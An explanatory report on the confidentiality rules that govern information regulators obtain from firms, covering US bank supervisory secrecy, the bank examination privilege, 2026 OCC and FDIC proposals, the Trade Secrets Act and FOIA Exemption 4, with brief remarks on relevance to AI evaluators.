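# Secrecy duties of regulators that hold firms' confidential information, and what they imply for AI evaluators

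## What do regulators learn from firms, and who could misuse it?

Government inspectors see information that firms keep from almost everyone else. A bank examiner reads the list of borrowers who have fallen behind on their loans, and a drug inspector reads the production records behind a medicine. Secrecy duties are legal limits on what those officials, and sometimes the firms themselves, may do with such information. In the United States, most of this law is in the rules on bank examinations, a criminal statute called the Trade Secrets Act, and the exceptions to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which opens federal agency records to anyone who asks. In the European Union, it is called professional secrecy. These duties now matter for AI evaluators, which are government or private bodies outside the developer that test an AI model or review the developer's safety work. They need access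 to much the same kind of material, but legislators wrote the existing rules for other inspectors.

### What an inspector receives

*Community Bank Supervision* (2018), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US federal agency that charters and supervises national banks, includes a model letter of 69 requests that examiners can start from when they visit a small bank. Some requests are routine, such as those for the organisation chart and insurance policies. Others cover information a bank would least want made public, including problem and past-due loans, loans to the bank's own directors, and loan-by-loan data with the fields the bank used to decide whom to lend to. Examiners can also request board minutes, internal audit reports with management's replies, risk assessments, the strategic plan, pending lawsuits and the circumstances behind them, diagrams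 of the computer network, and reports of attempted intrusions.

For software, the OCC's letter covers only a list of the main applications. But according to *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), a guide from the securities industry trade association SIFMA, regulators often request designs for new products, intellectual property (which could include source code), and AI models with their data sources and validation records. They also request the results of penetration tests, in which a firm pays people to try to break into its systems.

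Examiners also add their own judgments to the information they get from a bank. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) describes how examiners grade a bank from one (best) to five on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They combine these grades into an overall grade, the CAMELS rating, and write detailed comments on the bank's condition. Examination reports and supervisory letters of this kind are the core of what US regulators call confidential supervisory information (CSI), which they forbid others to disclose.

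Inspections of drug factories can reveal trade secrets, meaning commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. PLI's *FDA Enforcement*, a guide for lawyers, lists production records, stability studies, packaging studies and analytical methods among the documents that inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may see. Many of these will qualify as trade secrets, and a rival who held all of them would know a good deal about how to make the product. Inspectors' daily notes can contain trade secrets too, which is partly why the FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2025) classes the notes as confidential.

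If an FDA inspector thinks that conditions in a factory may have violated the law, the firm gets a list of observations called a Form 483. Former FDA commissioner Califf explains in *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483* that the form is not the agency's final action and that the firm has 15 business days to respond. Yet anyone can look for the form in the FDA's public reading room. The FDA releases this criticism while keeping the firm's recipe secret, whereas a bank may not publish even a good rating from its regulator.

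### Who could use it

A firm's competitors are the most obvious group that could misuse its information. A rival that obtains a process or formula avoids the cost of developing it, and the original owner cannot make it secret again. Banks have fewer secrets of this kind, but SIFMA says the terms they negotiate with technology vendors could cause substantial competitive harm if another firm obtained them. Some of this harm lessens as the information ages. In a proposed rule published in August, the OCC (2026) reasoned that records at least 25 years old should generally give competitors no unfair advantage, and it proposed to release them to FOIA requesters unless it had good cause to refuse. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises banks, proposed a 25-year limit in June, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive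 Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

Depositors who hear that a bank is in trouble can bring it down by withdrawing their money, even if it would otherwise have survived, because a bank lends out most of what it takes in and cannot repay everyone at once. *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, by the bank lawyer Tahyar (2018), traces the secrecy of bank examinations to a time before federal deposit insurance, when rumours could set off a run and panics were frequent. The OCC still lists runs among the dangers of uncontrolled disclosure, along with the loss of customers, investors and business partners. A drug maker can also lose customers after a bad inspection, but they cannot all demand their money back at once.

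A litigant could use this information as evidence. The OCC's request letter covers customer complaints, audits of areas with less than satisfactory ratings, and fair-lending self-assessments, in which a bank checks its own lending for discrimination. A document in which the bank has already identified a problem would give a plaintiff's lawyer a very strong starting point.

Attackers can exploit information even when it doesn't discredit the firm. A network diagram, for example, helps a hacker however well the bank runs its network. In July 2026 the main federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, set out a common approach to such material in their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026). They gave network diagrams, detailed penetration test results, technical details of control weaknesses and succession plans as examples of highly sensitive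 information. They will consider reading such documents on the bank's premises or systems instead of taking copies, and they promised to notify affected banks within 72 hours of establishing a material breach. The statement followed a cyber incident at the OCC, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). Officials' secrecy duties do little to prevent theft, so holding fewer copies protects the information better. SIFMA, which represents the firms, would go further and keep penetration tests and detailed network diagrams from leaving the bank at all.

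"Misuse" is too harsh a word for some of these uses. A depositor who withdraws savings from a failing bank is sensibly protecting himself, and a borrower who sues over a discriminatory loan refusal may be owed money. Both gain at the firm's expense, but the public may be better or worse off on balance. Only criminals gain from the network diagram. An argument for keeping information from attackers therefore does not necessarily justify keeping it from depositors or plaintiffs, even when the same file contains information useful to all of them.

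### Who made the information, and who had to hand it over

An inspection file contains both documents that the firm wrote for itself and judgments that the regulator formed about the firm. US bank regulators treat the two differently. Under the Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (eCFR, 2020), a document that a bank prepared for its own business purposes and keeps in its own files is not confidential supervisory information (CSI), but the copy in the Federal Reserve's files is. The OCC's August proposal illustrates a similar rule with a business plan. The bank may show anyone the copy on its own computers, but the copy that it gave the OCC during supervision is secret, even though the content is the same.

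This freedom does not extend to firm documents that include the regulator's views. A board memo that summarises the examiner's criticism contains supervisory information, no matter who wrote it. The OCC's proposal would treat a document the bank wrote in response to supervision the same way, even if it closely resembles one the bank produces for its own use.

The difference matters because disclosure harms different parties. If an agency reveals a firm's formula, the firm suffers, and the firm could have chosen to publish the formula itself. If the agency reveals its own rating of the firm, the firm may suffer too, but the agency also loses some of its freedom to be blunt. The agency may also face more scrutiny. Tahyar objects that confidentiality sometimes protects the supervisor from scrutiny more than it protects the bank.

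Submissions also differ in whether the firm had a choice. Banks must give examiners information under statutory authority, which the OCC's request letter cites for part of the work. A pesticide maker must submit data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its product, though the statute, in govinfo's *Protection of trade secrets and other information*, lets it mark the parts it considers trade secrets. A firm that calls its regulator about a fault nobody had asked about is sharing information voluntarily.

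Courts and agencies have cared whether a firm volunteered a document or had to hand it over, because that changes the case for secrecy. Publishing a volunteered document may lead firms to stop volunteering them. Publishing a required one should not stop the next firm from complying, so the agency needs another reason to withhold it, such as harm to the firm's competitive position. The OCC's FOIA rules have included a competitive-harm test for involuntary submissions. The agency proposed removing the test in 2024, citing consistency with the statute and case law, but never finished that rulemaking.

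In practice, firms can bargain a good deal over information that regulators have the legal power to demand. SIFMA reports that some firms offer regulators only an oral briefing on especially sensitive subjects, or decline to provide certain files. Under the July 2026 statement, the agencies rely on bank managers to identify highly sensitive information, and examiners then discuss with them how to review it. The examiners can still take the document for the record if they find a supervisory need.

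### Four legal tools

The simplest tool is a duty not to disclose, which binds the officials who learned the secret. The Federal Reserve forbids its officers, employees and agents to pass nonpublic information to anyone except colleagues who need it for their official duties, unless its rules or some other authority permit it. US food and drug law forbids anyone to use for their own advantage a trade-secret method or process learned through powers such as factory inspection. It also forbids them to reveal it, except to the responsible department's staff or to courts hearing cases under the same law.

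An exemption from public records law determines only whether an agency must release a record when someone requests it. FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person, and Exemption 8 covers material related to examinations of financial institutions. An exemption by itself allows the agency to refuse a request but doesn't forbid it to release the record. Congress recognized this difference in a note to a 2022 cosmetics law, which distinguishes information "prohibited from disclosure" under the food and drug law or the Trade Secrets Act from information "subject to withholding" under Exemption 4. The Federal Reserve withholds an exempt record from a FOIA requester only if it reasonably foresees harm from release or if some law prohibits disclosure.

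Neither tool settles what happens when a party to a lawsuit demands the document. The law handles such demands through privileges, which allow someone to keep relevant evidence out of a case. US bank regulators have a bank examination privilege for supervisory opinions and deliberations. It is qualified, so a court can override it if the litigant's need is strong enough. The privilege belongs to the regulator, and the OCC's proposal states that only the OCC can waive it. A litigant who wants supervisory material from the Federal Reserve must first apply to its General Counsel, explain why no other source will do, and commit to obtaining a protective order, a court order that keeps the material confidential.

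The last tool restricts what the firm may reveal about itself. The Federal Reserve treats supervisory information as its own property even when a bank holds it. The bank may share it with its directors, staff, lawyers and auditors when business requires, and with certain contractors under written agreements, but not with the public. The restriction also applies to individuals. *Confidential Supervisory Information* (Smith 2020) describes a Federal Reserve order against a former bank employee who had apparently given an examination report to the press.

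Different rules protect a firm's confidential information from different people. A duty of secrecy bars examiners from disclosing it to journalists, and a FOIA exemption lets the agency withhold it from competitors who request it. A plaintiff who subpoenas it must overcome a privilege. A bank may not publish its own CAMELS rating, so depositors will not find it in the bank's advertisements. A regime can have some of these protections without the others, and a firm deciding what to tell an inspector will want to know which is missing.

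Gateways are exceptions that let a regulator pass secret information to a named recipient for a named purpose. The Federal Reserve may share confidential supervisory information (CSI) with other bank regulators for legitimate supervisory purposes. Law enforcement agencies, including prosecutors, can apply for it in writing, and the Federal Reserve's General Counsel may agree if the agency needs the material for its official duties and gives satisfactory assurances of confidentiality.

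### Candor or compulsion

The usual defence of these rules is that firms tell inspectors more when what they say will stay secret. The OCC argues that secrecy makes both banks and examiners more candid. Banks that fear a public reaction become wary of sharing information, and examiners who fear causing one hold back criticism that would get a weakness fixed. Prescott and Slivinski add that disclosure would matter most to troubled banks. A bank that confides in its supervisor always bears the burden of dealing with the supervisor. If the supervisor publishes what it learns, the bank also faces the market's reaction, which doesn't harm a healthy bank but may badly harm an ailing one. Disclosure would therefore discourage banks from cooperating when they are in trouble, which is when the supervisor most needs their cooperation.

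The rival argument is that a regulator doesn't need a firm's trust if it has enough power over the firm. The law can require firms to keep records, open their premises and answer questions, and it can punish refusals and lies. The public then seems to accept secrecy in return for information the state could have compelled firms to provide anyway. Drug inspections give this view some support, since manufacturers know that a Form 483 may become public and inspectors still see the production records. Even Prescott and Slivinski allow that a supervisor who loses a bank's cooperation could spend more on collecting information. Supervisors already keep offices inside the headquarters of large banks and analyse data remotely.

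The two arguments differ mainly over information that is on no request list, such as a manager's suspicion that a risk model is wrong or a near miss that nobody wrote up. An inspector cannot demand a document that does not exist, and may not know what to ask. A legislature can require firms to report such things unprompted, but the penalty for silence applies only if someone can later prove that the manager knew.

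## How does US law keep bank examinations secret?

Three layers of law keep US bank examinations secret. Agency regulations forbid examiners and banks to disclose what an examination found. Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets the agency refuse public requests for the file. If someone suing the bank demands the file in court, the agency can claim the bank examination privilege, which judges created and can override. A separate statute covers legal advice that a bank shows its examiners. In the summer of 2026, the FDIC and the OCC proposed relaxing their regulations.

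### Rules that bind the bank

Each of the three main federal bank regulators has its own regulation on confidential supervisory information (CSI) in title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations: part 4 for the OCC, part 261 for the Federal Reserve and part 309 for the FDIC. All three ban disclosure, with listed exceptions. Dorsey's *The Bank Examination Privilege* (2017), a law firm's presentation, quotes the core of the OCC's current version. Examination records, including the bank's copy of its examination report, remain the OCC's property, and the bank may not disclose them without the OCC's written permission.

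The exceptions depend on which agency wrote the examination report. The OCC lets a bank share supervisory information, when business requires it, with its directors, officers, employees, attorneys and auditors, and in some cases with consultants. The Federal Reserve also allows sharing with affiliates, which are companies under common control with the bank, and with other service providers under written agreements. The FDIC is the strictest. According to its June proposal, *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a bank currently needs permission to share with almost anyone outside its own board and staff, even its accountant. The bank must describe the information in writing and explain why the recipient wants it, and a decision can take up to two weeks on average.

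Under the OCC's rules, a bank that receives a subpoena for supervisory information must immediately notify the agency, tell the person who wants the documents to apply to the OCC instead, and explain the rules to the court. In a 1997 letter, the OCC told a judge that it had directed a bank's lawyers not to produce 12 years of examination reports, even for the judge to inspect in private, because doing so would violate federal law.

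Courts have not always accepted that a regulation can have this effect. *In re Bankers Trust* arose from Procter & Gamble's lawsuit against its bank over derivatives. In that case, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held in 1995 that Congress had not given the Federal Reserve power to make a bank disobey a court's order to produce documents. The OCC's August 2026 proposal avoids that conflict by allowing disclosure when a federal court orders it, if the OCC has had a chance to appear and object. The regulations can delay litigants by sending them to the agency, but a judge may still make the final decision.

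### Exemption 8

Exemption 8 covers material contained in or related to examination, operating or condition reports that an agency uses to supervise financial institutions. According to the OCC, courts have said the exemption is meant to prevent runs on banks and to assure banks of enough confidentiality that they will cooperate fully with their regulators.

Courts have read the words "related to" broadly. In *Williams & Connolly v. OCC* (2014), a federal court in Washington applied them to any document logically connected to an examination report. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had already read the exemption broadly in *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978). A consumer group wanted examiners' findings on whether banks were telling borrowers the true cost of credit. Publishing the findings would probably not have caused a bank run, but the court let the agency withhold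 them because Congress had exempted examination reports as a class.

Since 2016, FOIA has also required an agency to foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects before it withholds a record. Cooperation between banks and examiners is one of those interests, so an agency can try to meet this test without predicting a bank run. Exemption 8 covers both facts and opinions. A journalist who requests an examination report may therefore get nothing, while a shareholder who subpoenas the same report may get part of it.

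### The bank examination privilege

American courts had treated examiners' reports as privileged since at least 1939, but they disagreed about what kind of privilege applied. Judge Ginsburg (1992), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Subpoena Served Upon Comptroller of Currency*, gave what became the standard account. Shareholders of Fleet/Norstar, which owned several banks, had accused the company of issuing misleadingly optimistic statements while the New England property market collapsed. They wanted the examination reports for September 1989 to April 1990, which they considered an objective record of Fleet's condition and of what its officers knew.

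Fleet refused, citing the agencies' rules, and a court in Rhode Island declined to order it to produce the reports. The shareholders then subpoenaed the OCC and the Federal Reserve. A trial judge in Washington ordered the agencies to hand over everything they had already given to Fleet, saying that he would not have done so if they had kept the documents to themselves. He also ordered them to produce the factual parts of their notes from interviews with Fleet's staff. The appeals court upheld the order on the interview notes but sent the dispute over the reports back to him.

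The trial judge was wrong to count the agencies' sharing with Fleet against them. An examiner's criticism has no effect unless the bank reads it. If showing a report to the bank ended the privilege, the agencies could protect only memos they had never sent to the bank.

Ginsburg based the privilege on how supervision works. Examiners comment and the bank responds, more or less constantly and with little formality. Managers need to answer questions openly and examiners need to be frank about their concerns, and he reasoned that both would be less candid without a privilege for what they tell each other. Other courts have followed, and by 2016 an appeals court or a trial court in every federal circuit had supported the privilege, according to Dorsey's *The Basics of the Bank Examination Privilege* (2016).

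The bank examination privilege covers the agency's opinions and recommendations. Under a definition from the Bankers Trust case, which Dorsey quotes, it also covers the bank's responses to them. It doesn't cover purely factual material. Courts took this distinction from the deliberative process privilege, which protects the internal debate behind a government decision. Releasing a bare fact usually reveals little about that debate, and a court needs facts to decide a case.

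Suppose a report records three missed payments on a $10 million loan to a developer, and the examiner doubts the bank will be repaid. The privilege does not protect the missed payments, which are facts, but it protects the examiner's opinion about repayment unless a court overrides it. Many sentences in reports mix fact and opinion, such as a criticism that the bank has set aside too little money against that loan. The Fleet shareholders argued that examination reports are essentially factual throughout. The D.C. Circuit has since told trial judges to decide in each case which parts are factual.

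The distinction fits poorly with the argument that secrecy makes banks candid. The agencies had to produce the factual parts of interview notes, which record what managers told examiners. If a manager admits that a group of loans has gone bad, a shareholder may obtain that fact, but the examiner's reaction to the admission is privileged. This often does the bank little harm, because a plaintiff can demand the bank's own loan files, which contain the same fact. In a 1985 case the OCC did not even claim the privilege for documents that a bank had submitted in its regular examinations. The bank has more to lose when a fact appears only in the manager's answer.

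Even privileged opinions are not safe, because the privilege is qualified. A court decides whether the litigant's need outweighs the agency's interest, using five factors from *In re Franklin National Bank Securities Litigation* (1979):

- how relevant the evidence is
- whether the litigant can get other evidence
- how serious the lawsuit and its issues are
- what role the government plays in the lawsuit
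- whether disclosure would make government employees more timid in future

In a case like Fleet's, the reports would be highly relevant to what the officers knew, and securities fraud is a serious accusation. But the shareholders could also question the officers and examine the loan files, and the examiners' conduct was not at issue, so those factors weigh against disclosure. Only the last factor directly concerns candor, and a judge has to guess at it because nobody can observe what an examiner would have written under a different rule. The factors also have no fixed weights, so when a bank and its examiner talk, neither can know whether a court will later disclose what they said.

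An agency can't strengthen its position by calling more documents confidential. The D.C. Circuit (1993) sent another dispute back to a trial judge and told him to construe privileges strictly and not to rely only on the Federal Reserve's regulations about supervisory information. If the documents were privileged, he should then weigh the Franklin factors. In a 1998 opinion, available on FindLaw, the same court held that the deliberative process privilege does not apply when the government's own intent is at issue in a lawsuit. By contrast, the Fleet shareholders wanted to prove fraud by the bank, and the regulators' decisions were only incidental to their case.

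Only the agency can waive the privilege, as National Law Review's *Does Your Outside Counsel Firm Understand Bank Examination Privilege* explains, so a bank cannot decide on its own to show a jury a favorable report, and it depends on the agency to defend the secrecy of an unfavorable one. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended*, a law-journal article, says secrecy is hard to preserve in lawsuits between a bank and a private opponent. The agency isn't a party to such a lawsuit, though its documents may decide the outcome.

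### Legal advice that the bank shows its supervisor

A bank's own documents can be more damaging than an examiner's report. For example, a bank may hire a law firm to investigate whether its loan officers discriminate, and the firm may conclude in a memo that they do. Attorney-client privilege normally lets the bank withhold that memo from its opponents in court, but a client usually loses the privilege by showing the document to an outsider. Without special protection, a bank that gave the memo to its examiner might also have to give it to rejected borrowers who sued.

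The regulators say they can demand such memos anyway. NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* disputes this claim, which it says appears to rest on their examination powers and on a need for privileged material to do their job. If the regulators are right, a bank without special protection could not avoid the risk.

In 2006 Congress enacted 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), under which someone who submits information to a federal bank regulator for any purpose in the supervisory process does not waive any privilege against other people. The bank therefore does not have to show that the examiner forced it to hand over the memo, but Congress left the dispute about compulsion open. The statute also covers submissions to state bank supervisors and foreign banking authorities, and Congress added the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2012. Another provision,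 12 U.S.C. 1821(t), preserves the privilege when one agency passes the memo to another.

Lawyers call this selective waiver, because the bank gives up its privilege against one recipient and keeps it against everyone else. In the discrimination example, the borrowers still can't get the law firm's memo, though they can demand the loan records that the firm studied. The statute doesn't stop the regulator from using the memo against the bank, so a bank deciding whether to volunteer it still has to worry about its supervisor, though no longer much about plaintiffs.

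Companies outside banking generally lack this protection. While the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Qwest, a telecommunications company, Qwest gave them more than 220,000 pages of privileged documents under written confidentiality agreements. Private plaintiffs then demanded the same documents. In *In re Qwest* (2006), the appeals court for the Tenth Circuit refused to block an order that Qwest produce them.

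Qwest had argued that companies would be less willing to cooperate with investigators if doing so meant losing their privilege. The court found no good evidence for this. Qwest itself had cooperated even though nearly every appeals court to consider selective waiver had by then rejected it. The confidentiality agreements did little to help its case, because they left the agencies largely free to use and share the documents. The judges considered selective waiver too large a change for a court to make without more support. Congress left selective waiver out when it enacted a general rule on waiver, Federal Rule of Evidence 502, in 2008.

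Qwest's conduct is only limited evidence against the candor argument. A company under criminal investigation may hope for leniency, which gives it a reason to cooperate even if private plaintiffs later benefit. A bank in a routine examination may have less to gain by volunteering its lawyers' advice. But the comparison shows that an agency's promise of confidentiality gives much weaker protection than a statute. An AI developer that showed its lawyers' advice to an evaluator would be in Qwest's position unless some other law protected it.

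### The proposals of 2026

The FDIC published its proposal on June 30, 2026, and the OCC published one in early August. Both proposals would let banks share more supervisory information without asking the agency first. *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) moved the FDIC's comment deadline to October 5, the same day comments closed on the OCC's proposal. Neither agency appears to have adopted a final rule, so the existing rules still apply.

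The OCC would define CSI in its regulations for the first time. Non-public OCC information would include any record that the agency may withhold under FOIA, and CSI would be the part covered by Exemption 8, or by Exemption 5 in connection with the bank examination privilege. (Exemption 5 protects privileged government memos and letters.) Examination reports and supervisory letters would be CSI, but confidential information about the OCC's own finances would not. The FDIC would keep one broad category of "confidential information", covering any FDIC record exempt from FOIA and anything derived from it.

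Both agencies would exclude a bank's own business records, as the Federal Reserve already does. The OCC's exclusion would not cover anything the bank prepared for a federal bank regulator in response to supervision or enforcement, or anything that includes the regulator's feedback.

The OCC's example of a business plan shows how this works. Suppose a bank writes a plan to double its lending to small firms. The plan is not CSI, and the bank may show it to an investor. The bank then sends a copy to its examiners at their request. The OCC's copy is CSI, so the agency can refuse to give it to a FOIA requester, but the bank can still show its own copy to the investor. If the examiners object that the bank has too little capital for the expansion, and the bank adds a paragraph to its plan describing the objection, that paragraph is supervisory feedback. The bank must remove it before showing the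 plan to the investor.

Without this exclusion, a bank could lose control of its plan by cooperating with an examiner. It could also put an embarrassing document out of a plaintiff's reach by sending the examiner a copy. The exclusion is still hard to apply. Simpson Thacher doubts, in *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), that either proposal does much to clarify the status of internal documents that discuss regulatory or compliance problems, and a bank under close supervision will have many of those.

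The OCC lists six situations in which a bank could share CSI without approval. The FDIC's list overlaps with it but has different conditions.

| Recipient | OCC proposal | FDIC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | Allowed without a confidentiality agreement | Allowed without a confidentiality agreement |
| Service providers | Must be incorporated in the US, need the information and sign an agreement; the bank keeps a log | Must sign an agreement |
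| Candidates for senior executive posts | One candidate at a time for each post, with board approval and an agreement | Only after a job offer, with an agreement |
| Possible merger partners | Up to three for each deal, during good-faith negotiations, with an agreement | Insured banks only; up to three in five years unless the parties have signed a merger agreement |
| A merger partner's advisers | US-based consultants and attorneys, with an agreement | Attorneys and auditors, but not consultants |
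| Nonprofits, including trade associations | For anonymised statistics or a trade association's advocacy, with an agreement | Not proposed, but the FDIC asked for comments |

The FDIC would also allow sharing with a shareholder who owns more than half of the bank's voting stock, and the OCC is still considering this. The confidentiality agreements would let the agency sue a recipient who broke them, even though the contract is between the recipient and the bank. Some conditions also protect examiners from pressure. For example, under the OCC's proposal, a merger partner must promise not to mention CSI in any agreement with the bank. Otherwise, a buyer could make a purchase depend on the next rating the examiners give the bank.

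The OCC's proposal would also tighten some rules. Attorneys and auditors can currently receive supervisory information without signing the new agreement. The proposal would treat them as service providers, who must accept OCC regulation and enforcement as if the bank were doing the work itself. Simpson Thacher expects this to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors. The FDIC's definition of a service provider expressly includes financial technology firms, but Morrison Foerster finds it unclear whether the OCC's does.

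Wider sharing might also weaken the privilege. The OCC argues that it would not, because a merger partner shares the agency's interest in getting the bank's problems fixed, and courts have sometimes let people with a common interest exchange privileged material. But a court might not accept this argument even if the OCC wrote it into its regulations, given the D.C. Circuit's 1993 instruction not to rely on regulations alone. State regulators worry that a bank might mistake their information for the FDIC's and disclose it by accident. CSBS, their national organisation, asked the FDIC for changes to prevent this.

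The direct savings would be small. The FDIC received about 2,900 requests to disclose confidential information over ten years, or roughly 300 a year, and estimates that its proposal would make about 23% of them unnecessary. It values the paperwork saved at just under $20,000 a year for the whole industry. It thinks the benefit of avoiding delays could be substantial in some cases, but lacks the data to estimate it. The OCC received only 102 requests about supervisory information in 2025. The request counts may understate the burden, because they leave out banks that wanted to share information but decided not to ask.

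### Two claims about secrecy

In its proposal, the OCC defends secrecy on the familiar ground that banks and examiners are more candid when they can count on it. But the agency also argues that the present rules give confidentiality too much weight compared with a bank's need to share information and the public's need to hold the OCC accountable. It adds that the breadth of the rules and their reference to criminal penalties have discouraged banks from deciding for themselves what they may disclose, and even from asking permission.

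These claims are compatible if candor depends mainly on who receives the information. A manager who fears a run has little reason to mind if the bank's technology contractor reads the examination report under a confidentiality agreement. Most of the six situations involve recipients like this, who work with the bank or hope to buy it. Merger partners are a harder case, because a deal can fail and leave a competitor knowing the bank's weaknesses. The OCC is considering another exception, which would let banks share CSI with each other, but it asks whether banks might press one another for disclosures and so discourage the candid exchange that secrecy is meant to protect.

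The OCC bases both claims on its supervisory experience, and it supports the complaint with feedback from banks and others who want to share more. It offers no measure of how much banks tell their examiners, or of how that changed when an agency loosened its rules. The FDIC's strongest evidence is that it has long approved most of the sharing it now wants to allow automatically, and that it has not seen sharing with affiliates endanger its confidential information. This supports dropping the paperwork for those recipients, but it is little help in predicting how candid banks would be if the information were shared more widely.

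## How do the Trade Secrets Act and FOIA Exemption 4 protect business information held by agencies?

Some industries have their own secrecy statutes, such as food and drug law's ban on revealing a manufacturer's methods. Firms in other industries that give business records to a federal agency rely mostly on two general laws. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority. FOIA's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the public. How much a firm can keep from the public depends largely on the meaning of "confidential," which the Supreme Court changed in 2019.

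### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*) applies to every officer and employee of the United States and to a few other people, such as private-sector employees assigned to an agency under a federal exchange programme. It doesn't list ordinary contractors, so an agency that hires a private laboratory to test a product would need a contract or another statute to bind the laboratory to secrecy.

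The Trade Secrets Act covers much more than trade secrets. Its list, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, includes a firm's processes, operations, style of work and apparatus, its confidential statistics, and the amount or source of its income, profits, losses and spending. The Act applies only if the official learned the information through the job, for example from an inspection or a report the firm filed.

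An official who breaks the Trade Secrets Act faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be dismissed. But according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived page from the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, the government must prove the official knew that a law, regulation or official policy forbade the disclosure.

The Trade Secrets Act bans only disclosures "not authorized by law", and FOIA is a law that authorises disclosure. If none of FOIA's exemptions covers a record, the agency must give it to the requester, and the employee who sends it commits no crime. A House committee explained this in a 1970s report, which the Department of Justice quotes in its guide to Exemption 4.

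In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4. On that view, even if an official thinks the public ought to know exempt business information, the agency may not release it unless another statute or a valid regulation authorises the release. The Act, a criminal statute, therefore turns Exemption 4's permission to withhold into something close to a duty.

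### How a firm can block a release

A firm that learns of a planned release will usually want to stop it, because prosecuting the official afterwards would not make the information secret again. In the 1970s Chrysler, as a government contractor, had to file reports on the make-up of its workforce. Officials decided to release some of these reports to FOIA requesters, and Chrysler sued to stop them. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit, because the plaintiff wants a record kept secret.

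In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that FOIA is "purely a disclosure statute" and gave Chrysler no right to prevent disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act gave it no right to sue either. But the Court accepted the core of Chrysler's argument under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, which lets people harmed by an agency's action ask a court to set it aside as unlawful. A release that would violate the Trade Secrets Act is unlawful, so the firm can block it without anyone being prosecuted.

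The government replied that its own regulations authorised the release. The Court disagreed for two reasons. The statute behind the regulations let department heads manage their offices and records, but not narrow a criminal law. The agency had also issued the regulations without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments. Accepting them would have let any agency authorise its own disclosures. A regulation can still authorise disclosure when Congress has delegated the power and the agency has followed the proper procedure.

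When the case returned to the lower court, the Third Circuit confirmed in *Chrysler Corporation v. Schlesinger* that judges review such decisions on the agency's own record. A firm therefore has to present its evidence to the agency first, and it can only do that if it knows about the request.

President Reagan's Executive Order 12600 (1987) requires agencies to set up procedures for telling firms when someone requests their confidential commercial information. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Farm Labor Organizing Committee v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2025) describes one example. A farmworkers' union had asked the Labor Department for records showing which tobacco companies bought from farms that had broken labor laws. The department told 76 growers and 20 buyers in writing that it would release their information unless they replied by a deadline. Eight growers and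 four buyers objected. The department then checked public sources for the information and withheld what the objectors wanted kept secret.

### Three tests for "confidential"

Most litigation over Exemption 4 concerns commercial or financial information that isn't a trade secret. The exemption protects such information only if it is privileged or confidential. FOIA doesn't define "confidential", so the courts had to define it.

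In *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), a conservation group wanted the financial records of companies that ran concessions in national parks. The D.C. Circuit ruled that information was confidential if its release was likely to impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in future, or to substantially harm the firm's competitive position. Courts later extended the test to cover releases that would harm the effectiveness of a government programme.

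The question about future information is the candor argument in the form of a legal test. The agency had to give a court some reason to think that firms would hold back information. This was difficult for records that the agency could demand again. The agency could still argue that firms would comply less carefully, and the Department of Justice claimed in 2009 that Exemption 4 helps make required submissions reliable.

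After *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), agencies no longer had to prove that disclosure would do harm when a firm had volunteered the information. A nonprofit institute set up by the nuclear power industry had given safety reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and an advocacy group asked for copies. The D.C. Circuit kept the 1974 test for information that the government had required, but held that volunteered information was confidential if the firm didn't customarily release it to the public.

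The advocacy group objected that regulators and industry could keep records from the public by arranging for firms to "volunteer" what the regulator could have demanded. The court answered that FOIA doesn't require agencies to use their powers in whatever way makes the most information public. That is a fair reading of the statute, but it gave regulators an awkward choice between requesting a report, which the public would then probably never see, and ordering it, in which case they might have to publish it.

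The Supreme Court rejected the harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much individual grocery stores took in from food stamps. The lower courts ordered disclosure because they didn't expect it to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed them 6–3 (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, 2019). Justice Gorsuch wrote that "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress enacted FOIA in 1966, and that the statute didn't mention competitive harm.

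Under the 2019 ruling, information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Agriculture Department had long given stores that assurance, so the justices didn't decide whether a firm always needs one. Justice Breyer, joined by two others, would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

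The first half of this test depends mostly on how a company handles its information. Judges have considered who inside the company can open a document, whether it is marked confidential, whether outsiders had to sign agreements before seeing it, and whether the information is already public. One court refused to treat a business's street address as confidential because the business had put it on its website.

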